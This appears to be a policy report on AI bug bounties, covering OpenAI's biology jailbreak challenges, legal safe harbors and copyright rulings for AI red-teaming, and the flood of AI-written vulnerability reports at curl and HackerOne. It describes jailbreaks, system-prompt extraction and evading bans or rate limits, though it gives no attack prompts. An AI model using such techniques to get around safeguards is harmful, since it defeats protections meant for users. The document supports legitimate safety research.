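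| Triage of safety reports | OpenAI |
| Moving a report between the public programs | OpenAI |
| When a researcher may publish a security flaw | OpenAI |

The 2024 rules required researchers to keep vulnerabilities confidential until OpenAI's security team gave permission to publish. OpenAI said it aimed to do so within 90 days of receiving a report. This was a target, so a researcher who had heard nothing after 90 days still had no clear right to publish. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, gives no timeframe. OpenAI's security program also followed Bugcrowd's standard disclosure terms, but OpenAI's policy took precedence over any conflicting agreement.

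OpenAI can also assign numbers in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public catalog of security vulnerabilities, to flaws that outsiders find in its products (OpenAI, 2025). This gives it some control over the permanent public record. Its policy covers technical vulnerabilities that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. A company that assigns its own numbers usually knows its products best, but it also has a reason to interpret such a policy narrowly.

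Bugcrowd provides some information that outsiders would otherwise have to get from OpenAI. Its public pages show how many reports have earned rewards and the recent average payment. Days after the Safety Bug Bounty opened, Quinn could see that it had paid for two reports, at an average of $500. These figures don't show what the flaws were or how many reports OpenAI rejected.

### The private biology bounties

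OpenAI has announced a series of biology bounties since July 2025. In each of the first three, researchers had to find one prompt that, from a new conversation, would make the model answer every question in a fixed set.

| Announced | Product tested | Questions | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 |
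| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models | Not stated | $50,000 |

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited people with experience in attacking AI systems, in security, or in chemical and biological risks. One of its two prizes was $10,000 for the first team to answer all ten questions with several different jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) kept both prizes but added a requirement that the prompt not trigger moderation.

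OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five and no longer listed the $10,000 prize for using multiple jailbreaks, although it allowed smaller awards for partial success. Dropping the prize weakened the test somewhat, since a real attacker can use a different jailbreak for each question, as two of the four winning teams in Anthropic's public challenge did. The results would apply most directly to Codex, because safeguards can work differently in another product that uses the same model.

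OpenAI (2026) turned the biology bounty into a continuing program in July and doubled the top reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on July 27. Earlier rounds had promised the top prize only to the first person to find a universal jailbreak. The July announcement offers the reward for "a universal jailbreak" and does not specify whether more than one person could earn it.

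Applicants send their details to OpenAI, which chooses the participants and gives them access to what it calls the "bio bug bounty platform". OpenAI does not say in any of the four announcements who operates this platform, or whether the operator helps grade answers or only handles accounts and messages. The operator could be Bugcrowd, another contractor or OpenAI itself. OpenAI sets the challenge and rewards, and has discretion over awards for partial success.

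Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the first three rounds, it covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. OpenAI has as much reason as Anthropic to keep working biology jailbreaks secret, but the case for keeping all communications secret is weaker. If OpenAI rejected a jailbreak that a participant thought had met the challenge, the participant could not publish the exchange to let others judge.

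The announcements contain no results from any round, not even how many people took part, how long they worked or whether anyone won. OpenAI doubled the reward for GPT-5.5 during its test, which may have been because nobody had succeeded, or because the company had learned something useful and wanted more attempts. Anthropic was similarly secretive but published such figures for several of its tests, and OpenAI could do the same without revealing any prompts. Without those figures, outsiders can infer little from the $50,000 offer about how hard a universal jailbreak is to find.

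### Comparing the rewards

The published maximums are $172,000 for a security flaw (with every bonus), $50,000 for a biology jailbreak and $7,500 for a safety flaw. Pogorelec describes the November increase as applying to security bounties and mentions no change to the safety maximum.

Typical payments for security and safety flaws may be much closer than the maximums. In March 2026, the maximum for a security flaw was 13 times that for a safety flaw, but the recent average was only 18% higher, at $590.95 against $500. The comparison is weak because the safety average rests on only two payments and the security average predates the November increase. At $50 an hour, and with the 38% chance of payment from the earlier invented example, the $7,500 safety maximum would justify about 57 hours of work, while a $500 reward would justify less than four.

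A bounty depends on how hard a flaw is to find and how useful one more report would be, so the higher maximums for security flaws don't show that OpenAI cares most about security. Prompt injections may be common enough that OpenAI can get plenty of reports for less money. Fixing one may also do less good than repairing a broken permission check, because similar attacks remain. Both would be reasons to pay less per report even if OpenAI took the total harm from hijacked agents very seriously.

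The comparison between the two email leaks is more troubling, because both do the user the same harm but the possible reward is four times as large for the one caused by a permission error. A skilled researcher who can do both kinds of work therefore has a good reason to look for permission errors rather than test agents. OpenAI may be content with that if its own staff test agents thoroughly, but the bounty figures don't indicate whether they do.

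The biology reward also shows that OpenAI values some jailbreaks. Although the public program excludes jailbreaks, OpenAI pays over six times the safety program's maximum for a universal biology jailbreak from someone it has approved. Under their published rules, neither program offers payment for an equally powerful jailbreak for cyberattacks.

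## HackerOne's legal safe harbor for AI research

Anthropic and OpenAI pay approved researchers to attack their models' biology safeguards. Someone who tests a model without approval often breaks the developer's terms of service, and could lose their account or face legal action. In January 2026, HackerOne published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard safe harbor that its customers can adopt for this kind of testing.

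### What a tester risks

Suppose a researcher suspects that cleverly worded requests will make a company's image generator produce racist pictures. The researcher opens an account, sends several hundred such requests and publishes the results.

The first legal worry is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law. It allows lawsuits and criminal charges against people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access. A researcher may have a valid account but use it in a way the company forbids. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that developers could sue over this kind of use, although they acknowledge that the legal analysis is complex.

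Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research. But AI research can also look for problems that are not security flaws in the usual sense, such as a model producing racist pictures. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne pressed the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

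Researchers also feared that Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) might cover a model's safeguards. The section prohibits people from getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Willful violations for private financial gain can be crimes, which might especially worry someone hoping for a bounty.

The company can also enforce its terms of service by suing for breach of contract or, much more easily, by closing the account. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended the most. It repeatedly banned Reid Southen, an artist who was showing that the generator reproduced copyrighted images, and kept his subscription fees. Southen later helped write the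 2024 proposal.

The risk of losing an account can matter more than the risk of a lawsuit. Suppose a researcher has a 1 in 1,000 chance of facing a lawsuit that costs $100,000 to defend, and a 1 in 10 chance of losing an account that costs $2,000 to replace. The expected cost is $100 for the lawsuit and $200 for the account. The lawsuit still matters because few researchers could afford to defend one, but a safe harbor that covers only lawsuits would leave the larger expected cost in place.

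There is little good evidence of how much research these risks prevent. Longpre et al. relied on informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues, which they note leaves out people who were too worried to start. In a survey by HackerOne (2022), more than half of hackers said they had found a vulnerability and not reported it. As their reason, 12% cited threatening legal language and 20% cited an organization that had been difficult to work with. Most of them did conventional security work, but their answers suggest that legal promises would solve only part of the problem.

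### The 2024 proposal for two safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven AI companies and proposed that developers make two voluntary commitments. One is a legal safe harbor, under which the company would:

- not threaten or bring legal action against researchers who follow its disclosure policy;
- treat their research as "authorized" under the CFAA and make no claim under section 1201;
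- waive any terms of service that would forbid the research;
- make the researcher's good faith known if someone else sues.

In return, researchers would test only systems in scope, avoid harming users and report vulnerabilities promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. After that they could publish unless doing so would break the law.

The other commitment, a technical safe harbor, protects researchers' accounts. Companies would explain suspensions, hear appeals, restore accounts closed by mistake and make reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith researchers. They would also promise not to block research merely because it was against their interests.

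One objection to a safe harbor is that attackers would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection depends on what people do, which a court can judge afterwards. Someone who sells a jailbreak instead of reporting it has no protection. This answer works well for the legal safe harbor, since the company can still sue an attacker. It works less well for protecting accounts from suspension, because a company that waits to see whether a user reports a weapons jailbreak may act too late. Companies also have a commercial reason for caution, since broad safe harbors can cost them money in the economic model of bug bounties.

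The proposal offers two ways around this problem. Universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance and give them access through their own accounts, taking responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. But the proposal acknowledges that a company could choose only a few friendly partners. Alternatively, the company could suspend an account immediately and then give the researcher a transparent appeal, ideally with independent reviewers. For the most dangerous tests, an appeal seems safer than a promise never to suspend, though the suspension would still interrupt the research.

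Longpre and colleagues say the most important condition of the legal safe harbor is that the company should not have sole discretion to decide who acted in good faith. At the time, Anthropic and Meta both reserved that discretion, and their safe harbors covered only conventional security research.

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Cohere, another model developer, allowed stress testing and adversarial attacks but made no explicit legal promise, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea of a safe harbor. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, which shares several authors with the proposal, repeated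 the assessment that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

### The request for a copyright exemption

While researchers were asking companies for promises, some also asked the government to change the rules. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from section 1201 on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Supporters of an exemption must show by a preponderance of the evidence that the ban harms lawful uses of copyrighted works or is likely to do so.

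Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. HackerOne, OpenPolicy and the Hacking Policy Council, a group that works on laws affecting security research, supported the petition and wanted the exemption to cover other harmful outputs too. HackerOne argued that the existing exemption for security research might not protect someone studying discrimination, for example in housing or lending. A group of academics, including several of the 2024 proposal's authors, also supported the petition. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner sent letters stressing the value of such research.

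The opponents included an app industry group, the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition called Joint Creators. They argued that the exemption was so broad it might cover disc players with AI features. They also said the supporters had not shown which technical measures they needed to bypass, and that Congress should settle the matter while the technology was new.

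The Register recommended denying the requested exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian denied it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024) describes the research as valuable and likely noninfringing but concludes that the main obstacle is the company's control of its own online service, which an exemption would not change. A researcher with an exemption could still lose an account for breaking the terms of service.

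The Register also thought section 1201 probably did not apply to the techniques that supporters described.

| Barrier | How researchers get past it | Why section 1201 probably does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Account requirement | Open a new account after a ban | The login system receives valid credentials and works as designed |
| Rate limit | Slow down requests or use different internet addresses | The limit restricts how often people use the service, but they need no special information or process to gain access |
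| Model safeguards | Use jailbreak prompts | Almost endless other prompts get through, and the system processes a jailbreak like any other prompt |

The Register of Copyrights concluded only that section 1201 does not cover opening new accounts after a ban, without endorsing the practice. Someone who broke into the login system could still violate section 1201.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that the Copyright Office must consult, agreed about accounts and rate limits but supported an exemption. It thought a jailbreak could violate section 1201 if it made a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide its answers. The Register disagreed, but a court might side with the NTIA. The dispute has some practical importance because OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays for some leaks of proprietary information.

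NTIA and the Register also disagreed about the evidence. NTIA accepted academics' statements that fear of section 1201 discouraged research. The Register wanted an example of a project that someone had changed or abandoned for that reason. Supporters cited a study of jailbreaks that had mostly left out Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated attempts led to account suspensions. But the study did not attribute this to copyright law, and it reported no trouble testing chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Southen had finished the Midjourney project by opening two more accounts.

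The Register's reasoning about accounts is persuasive, but the demand for examples is hard to meet because research that someone decided not to start produces no paper to cite. However, the Register worried that granting an unnecessary exemption would imply that ordinary jailbreaking was illegal without one, which could leave cautious researchers worse off when the exemption expired.

Another weakness of the supporters' draft was that it covered research on other people's computer systems only with the owner's authorization, but authorized researchers do not need an exemption. NTIA would have removed that condition. The Register had serious reservations about removing it, partly because companies pay to run a model for people who have no right to use it.

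The refusal was in some ways good for researchers. Harley Geiger, who had testified for the Hacking Policy Council, and Tanvi Chopra explain why in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. Someone threatened under section 1201 over a jailbreak prompt can now cite the government's copyright experts in reply. But the decision provides no formal protection and does not affect liability under the CFAA. Breaking encryption to study an AI system for non-security purposes is probably still illegal.

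The next round has begun, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* groups the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. It gives supporters until December 7, 2026 to submit evidence, and the resulting exemptions would apply from October 2027. If company terms are the main obstacle, companies can remove much of that obstacle themselves in the meantime.

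### What companies promise under the AI safe harbor

HackerOne introduced a model promise for security research, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, in November 2022. The AI version, from January 2026, uses much of the same language. HackerOne says the AI version follows recommendations that include the work of Longpre and colleagues and a related policy memo, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024).

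The table compares HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* with HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*.

| Clause | Security version | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Protected activity | Access "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw | Access or use to test, evaluate, investigate or correct a flaw, vulnerability or "unintended outcome" |
| Main condition | A good-faith effort to follow the program's guidelines while it is active | Work on a system the company owns or controls, "reported to us while this program is active" |
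| Use of the findings | Mainly to make that class of product, or its users, safer | Mainly to make that AI system, or its users, safer |
| Terms of service | The company waives conflicting restrictions | The company exempts the research "on a limited basis" |
| Legal action | The company will not sue or report the researcher | The same |
| Action by someone else | The company will make the researcher's good faith known | The same, if the researcher asks and the company has the information |

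The AI version protects a wider range of research. Racist pictures from an image generator could count as an "unintended outcome" even if the company's security is perfect. The definition also drops the word "solely", which should help a researcher who wants to fix a problem but also hopes to earn a bounty or publish a paper.

Other parts of the safe harbor are narrower. Taken literally, the reporting condition could exclude someone who tests a model for bias and finds none, since there may be nothing to report. Someone who wants to publish without first telling the company would also have little protection. These limits make more sense for a bounty program, which exists to get reports, than for academic research, where a negative result can be useful.

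The clause about how researchers use their findings could also cause trouble. A rejected job applicant is not a user of the employer's hiring software, so a study that protects applicants does not clearly fit the wording. The researcher could argue that a less discriminatory system is a safer one, but HackerOne could remove the doubt by adding "or those affected by it" to the clause.

The promise not to sue explicitly covers bypassing technological measures, so an adopter gives up section 1201 claims against good-faith researchers. This partly makes up for the lack of a government exemption. But the promise covers only measures that protect "the AI system in scope", and HackerOne tells customers that adopting the safe harbor does not change a program's scope.

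A company could therefore display the badge and still refuse reports of jailbreaks. If its model is listed in the program but jailbreaks are ineligible for rewards, the safest reading is that testing is probably protected but unpaid. If the model is not listed, the protection is much less certain. HackerOne advises researchers to ask the company first when the rules do not cover what they plan to do.

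Some conduct may fall outside the definition of good faith. HackerOne's examples include refusing to hand over findings without payment, causing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data and copying an AI system to build a competitor. Researchers can still hope for a bounty when they submit a report, as long as they don't make payment a condition of sharing their findings.

The largest omission is protection for researchers' accounts. An adopter exempts good-faith research from its terms, which removes one reason for suspending a researcher, but it does not explicitly promise to keep the account open, hear an appeal or restore access. HackerOne therefore adopted most of the proposal's legal safe harbor and almost none of its technical one. Researchers had actually suffered account suspensions, which the Register identified as a main obstacle.

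Adopters also cannot make promises for other organizations. Suppose a travel company builds a chatbot on another developer's model and adopts the safe harbor. A researcher who jailbreaks the chatbot has the travel company's permission, but the model's developer could still object and cut off access. In the copyright proceeding, HackerOne raised the opposite case, in which the developer takes part in a bias bounty but the businesses running its model do not. In either case, the researcher needs permission from both the developer and the business using its model.

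The safe harbor also does not bind prosecutors, who could learn of the research even if the adopter keeps its promise not to report the researcher. Calling the work "authorized activity" may still help, because liability under the CFAA depends on whether someone had authorization. GitHub, the code-hosting company, goes further by naming both the CFAA and the DMCA in its own safe harbor. Some images are illegal to generate in some places whatever the purpose, and a company's permission cannot change that. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments protect that kind of testing.

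### Who has adopted it

There is little public evidence that leading AI developers have adopted the AI safe harbor. HackerOne (2026) named no adopters in its January 20 launch announcement, although it listed Anthropic as a customer. When it launched the security version in 2022, it named KAYAK, GitLab and Yahoo as early adopters. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI replied to CyberScoop's request for comment on the AI version.

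The best available count covers only the older promise, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the maker of an automated hacking tool, checked 590 programs visible to a logged-in HackerOne user on May 6, 2026, and found that 171 (29%) had it. Some of the other 71% may still have offered protection, because a company can write its own safe harbor, as Anthropic does.

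HackerOne now turns on the older safe harbor for every new program, and customers must ask their HackerOne representative to opt out. The AI version is off until the customer selects it, though HackerOne labels that choice "Recommended". Once a customer turns it on, only HackerOne can turn it off. Programs with either safe harbor display a public badge.

HackerOne's public records for Anthropic's programs have one field for the older safe harbor and another for the AI safe harbor. Both fields were empty in the public bounty's first policy, dated May 7, 2026, and a copy of the record from June 13 shows no later version. In the closed disclosure program's record, the older safe harbor was marked "true" and the AI field was empty.

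An empty field could mean that Anthropic had refused, that it had not yet decided, or that nobody had filled in the setting. Several unrelated fields were empty too. The absence of the older safe harbor is more surprising than that of the AI version, because the older one should be on by default for new programs. But if the bounty had existed privately before May, HackerOne might not have treated it as new.

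OpenAI's public programs are on Bugcrowd and Google runs its own, so neither would display a HackerOne badge on its programs. Both could still copy the safe harbor text, which is short and public. The companies with the most widely used models would protect researchers more by doing so than dozens of smaller HackerOne customers could.

### How much the badge reveals

HackerOne says that adopters can "clearly signal" that AI testing is welcome. The signal is credible only if a company that intends to threaten researchers would lose more by sending it than a company that does not. The badge meets this test to some degree, because only a hostile company gives up a legal threat it might have used.

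The default setting affects how much an observer can learn. In an invented example, 80% of companies are friendly to good-faith researchers and 20% are hostile. If companies must choose the badge, 60% of the friendly ones and 10% of the hostile ones do so. The chance that a company with the badge is friendly is then

(0.80 × 0.60) ÷ (0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.10) = 0.48 ÷ 0.50 = 96%

If the badge is on by default, many hostile companies will keep it because they never look at the setting.

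| Invented example | Company must choose the badge | Badge is on by default |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly companies with the badge | 60% | 95% |
| Hostile companies with the badge | 10% | 80% |
| Chance that a company with the badge is friendly | 96% | 83% |
| Chance that a company without it is friendly | 64% | 50% |

Without any badge, an observer would put the chance at 80%. Seeing a default badge therefore barely changes that estimate, while seeing one the company chose to display changes it considerably. A missing badge is more worrying when the badge is on by default, because the company probably had to ask for its removal. This suggests that HackerOne's AI badge is the better signal, even though the older badge protects more people because it is the default.

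The comparison depends on the invented percentages and covers only one kind of hostility. A company that would never sue a researcher might still close accounts, reject valid reports or leave flaws unfixed. It could do all of these and still display the badge honestly, so customers learn little from the badge about how safe the product is.

Withdrawing the promise is also fairly easy. A company cannot remove the badge by itself because the AI setting is locked, but HackerOne has a commercial reason to help a paying customer that asks. HackerOne says that a company cannot retroactively withdraw a safe harbor from research it already covers. A researcher would be wise to save a dated copy of the program page before testing, in case the company later changes it.

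### When the badge and the policy disagree

HackerOne advises organizations not to decide unilaterally whether someone acted in good faith. The two sides should try to agree and, if they cannot, look to "best practices and standards". This comes close to the condition that Longpre and colleagues consider most important, but HackerOne includes it in its guide and not in the statement that companies adopt. HackerOne also doesn't name anyone to settle the disagreement.

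Shortly before Anthropic's disclosure program closed, HackerOne's record listed it under the Gold Standard Safe Harbor. In the program's policy, however, Anthropic said it would not pursue legal action against people who, "in our sole determination", had made a good-faith effort to follow its rules. A researcher who relied on the listing would expect a shared standard, but the policy let Anthropic alone decide whether the researcher had made that effort.

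In 2022, HackerOne said that adopters would replace their existing safe harbor with the standard one, which should have prevented this conflict. Its current guide makes each organization "wholly responsible" for its own guidelines. HackerOne either did not check for the conflict or allowed it, and either is poor practice for a badge meant to save researchers from comparing legal texts.

Anthropic kept the "sole determination" wording in its public bounty. Neither safe harbor is recorded for that program, so the wording does not visibly contradict one, but researchers get a weaker promise. Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith if they follow its rules, which include complying with all applicable laws. That condition is somewhat circular, because researchers want a safe harbor partly because they may be unsure what the law allows. Unlike HackerOne's statements, the policy also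 does not declare their work authorized.

Anthropic invites people to email it about jailbreaks, but its safe harbor covers only those who "research and disclose vulnerabilities" under a policy that puts jailbreaks out of scope. Someone who accepts the invitation cannot be sure of having any legal protection for their testing. Anthropic could largely fix this by adopting HackerOne's AI safe harbor and removing the conflicting wording.

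The company has the logs, knows what data a tester reached and may need to act within minutes to stop an attack. These are much better reasons for allowing an immediate suspension than for giving the company the final say over whether it has to keep its own promise. A mediator could review the logs later without delaying the response to an attack.

### Who could enforce the promise

A researcher could use the safe harbor mainly as a defense. If an adopter sued over good-faith testing, the researcher could show the court the published statement and argue that the company had authorized the work. HackerOne calls such a statement a "binding commitment". Neither of HackerOne's versions gives the company sole power to judge good faith, so a court could decide for itself. Under Anthropic's wording, the researcher would first have to persuade the court not to accept the company's judgment.

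Suing the company would be less attractive to a researcher. If the company made threats but never sued, the researcher's financial loss might be small and the legal fees large. If the company closed the researcher's account, the researcher would struggle to show a broken promise, because the company never explicitly promised to keep the account open. The researcher would also have to cooperate with HackerOne's mediators before going to court.

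HackerOne could act much faster by removing the badge or refusing to host the program. But its guide describes no procedure for investigating a broken safe harbor promise, and HackerOne would be punishing a paying customer. Removing the badge would also protect future researchers only by warning them, since the company would no longer be making the standard promise. A better first step would be to make the company withdraw its threat and correct its policy.

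The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take action against companies for deceptive practices, which broadly means misleading customers about something that matters to their decisions. A company that displayed the badge while routinely threatening good-faith researchers would be a plausible target. Researchers who pay for accounts are customers. HackerOne also tells organizations that their other customers may come to expect the protections, so the badge can also serve as marketing.

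A single disputed case would be much weaker, because the company could say it honestly believed the researcher had acted in bad faith. "Sole determination" wording would also help the company, at least if customers could easily see it. The FTC chooses its own cases, so a researcher can complain but cannot make it act. Banks and government agencies, both of which use HackerOne, are largely outside the FTC's authority.

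HackerOne could make all three kinds of enforcement easier with little effort. It could check a program's policy for conflicting language before displaying a badge, and publish the date on which each company adopted or withdrew the safe harbor. A court, a mediator or the FTC would then have a clear record of what the company had promised when the research took place.

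## How AI-written reports changed bug bounty programs

A safe harbor gives people more reason to report flaws, but by 2026 many bug bounty programs already had more reports than they could comfortably check, because AI tools had made reports easy to write. Many of the early AI-written reports were wrong. Later ones were more often accurate, but someone still had to read them.

### Why cheap reports are expensive to receive

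An invalid report earns no reward but still takes up staff time. A senior engineer at Elastic, a search software company, spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report, according to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*. The sender may have spent only a few minutes and very little money, so the expected gain can be positive even with a 1% chance of payment, and it makes sense to send many guesses.

The company's cost for each useful report is

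triage hours per valid finding = hours per report ÷ share of reports that are valid

A hypothetical program receives 100 reports a month, spends an hour on each and finds that 20% are valid. The number of reports then rises to 500 a month.

| Invented example | Before | Five times the reports, valid share falls | Five times the reports, same valid share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a month | 100 | 500 | 500 |
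| Valid share | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Valid findings | 20 | 25 | 100 |
| Triage hours | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Triage hours per valid finding | 5 | 20 | 5 |

If the share of valid reports falls to 5%, the company spends 400 more hours to get five more findings, or 80 hours for each additional finding. At $50 an hour, that is $4,000 of staff time, more than the average reward for a high-severity vulnerability in Walshe's data. If the share stays at 20%, each finding costs no more than before, but the company still needs about three full-time people to read the reports, and its engineers have 100 vulnerabilities to fix each month instead of 20.

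### How curl ended its bounty

The curl project has had both problems. It makes a free program and software library for transferring data, with perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars and other devices. It started a bounty with HackerOne in April 2019. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, reported that the project was getting about two reports a week and that only about 5% of that year's reports had identified genuine vulnerabilities. About 20% were "AI slop", meaning worthless text from a language model. Most of the invalid reports were not obviously AI-written, although Stenberg suspected AI in many of them.

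Three or four of the seven people on curl's security team typically spent 30 minutes to three hours each on a report, according to CoClaw, a website that collected Stenberg's figures. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. Since only 5% of reports were valid, the team spent roughly 30 to 240 hours on reports for each genuine vulnerability.

Stenberg first tried milder measures, according to the Linux news site LWN. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned some of them, but a banned user could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped only a little. At Wordfence, which runs a bounty for WordPress software, the share of reports declaring AI use rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% the following spring, according to Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research*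 (2026). Stenberg's experience with declarations is a reason to treat these figures as minimums.

In January 2026, curl received seven reports within 16 hours, and none of them identified a vulnerability (ITPro, 2026). Stenberg announced that month in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the program was ending, and the rewards stopped on January 31.

The project also left HackerOne for GitHub's free reporting tool, but returned on March 1, still without rewards. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg explained that GitHub's tool emailed the full text of confidential reports and gave the team no way to label or publish invalid ones. He wanted to publish every report, including the bad ones, once the team had dealt with it.

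The reports then became better and more frequent. In April 2026, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem, that 15% to 16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities and that nearly all reporters used AI. By late May, more than one report was arriving each day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to *The pressure* (2026). If each report took as much work as in 2025, the team was spending about two-thirds less time per genuine vulnerability, but its total workload had risen from 3–24 hours a week to at least 10–84.

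The effect of ending the rewards is hard to separate from the effect of better AI models because both changes came at about the same time. Better models probably explain most of the improvement in quality, since maintainers of more than 25 other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. Ending the rewards may have discouraged some careless reporters, but it did not keep the number of reports down for long.

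In July 2026, curl stopped accepting any vulnerability reports, a break that Stenberg called the *curl summer of bliss* (2026). The maintainers went back to work they had neglected, and some took holidays. Stenberg judged the break a success in *What the bliss taught us* (2026), but he did not yet know whether attackers had benefited. The team had feared that a large number of saved-up reports would follow, but only seven arrived in the first week back, one of them a genuine vulnerability of low severity (Stenberg, 2026).

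The break could have done much more harm. On September 15, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a victim's computer, though only under very rare conditions. It was curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023. If Tong had found it in early July, an ordinary report through HackerOne would have had to wait until August.

Since October 26, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities openly on GitHub, where anyone can help assess and fix them. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and his other posts that autumn, Stenberg accepts that attackers will also see these flaws earlier. He says more than 90% of submissions in recent years were clearly below high severity, so HackerOne should now receive only a small fraction of curl's reports.

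### GitHub's two programs and several pauses

GitHub kept paying for reports, but newcomers can no longer earn its best rewards. Since July 27, 2026, it has run a public program and an invitation-only one, both on HackerOne. GitHub (2026) said its queue was growing and it wanted fewer low-effort and AI-generated reports, but did not say how many reports it received or how many were valid.

| Severity | Public reward | Invitation-only reward | Findings needed to qualify |
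|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 |

The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports that a critical finding previously earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more in GitHub's public program. A newcomer who qualifies with two high-severity findings now gets $10,000 for work that would earn an invited researcher $40,000. Payouts are more predictable, though, because GitHub has replaced its wide ranges with fixed amounts.

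Other programs stopped paying. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, still accepts reports but has "temporarily suspended" its rewards because of the number of illegitimate AI-generated reports, according to its policy on HackerOne. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that software companies had used since 2012 to reward people for finding flaws in shared software, paused new submissions for a different reason. HackerOne said that AI was finding flaws faster and that the balance between finding and fixing them had to change, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. The fund had spent 80% of its money on finding flaws.

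Some programs may have paused for reasons unrelated to AI. CodeAI, an education nonprofit, has paused its paid program on Bugcrowd and takes unpaid reports by email. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives no reason for the pause.

### HackerOne's growth figures

HackerOne's account of 2026 is much more cheerful than curl's. Its main figures cover different periods and count different things.

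| Figure | Period | What HackerOne counted |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions up 76% | A year, reported in spring 2026 | Vulnerability reports, valid or not |
| Submissions up 130% | Third quarter of 2026 against the same quarter of 2025 | Reports, valid or not |
| Payouts up 26% | First half of 2026 against the first half of 2025 | Money paid to researchers |
| Valid AI vulnerability reports up 222% | Two years to mid-2026 | Valid reports of flaws in AI systems |

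The payout figure comes from an interview with Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive (Zorz, 2026, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*). In *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, Sprague (2026) put the half-year total at more than $47 million, which implies about $37 million a year earlier.

Payouts rose much more slowly than submissions. HackerOne said in the spring that about 25% of findings were confirmed exploitable and that this share had held steady. If so, the number of confirmed findings also rose by about 76%, and the average payment for each fell by roughly 28% (1.26 ÷ 1.76 = 0.72). This estimate is rough because the periods differ, payments lag behind reports and some programs pay nothing. But it fits Sprague's statement that easy findings now pay less.

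The 222% increase is in valid reports about flaws in AI systems, such as leaked system prompts, not in reports written with AI. HackerOne received 3.22 times as many of these reports as two years earlier, but HackerOne (2026) does not give the starting number. Sprague says the number of programs that accept reports about AI systems doubled over the same period, so valid reports per program rose by about 60%.

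A year earlier, HackerOne's *3 Signals You Can’t Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report* put the growth in valid AI reports at 210% in a single year. Together, the two figures would mean that valid AI reports grew by only about 4% in the latest year, but HackerOne may have changed how it counts. In 2025, it also said that the number of programs covering AI had risen 270% in one year, which is hard to reconcile with the number only doubling over two years.

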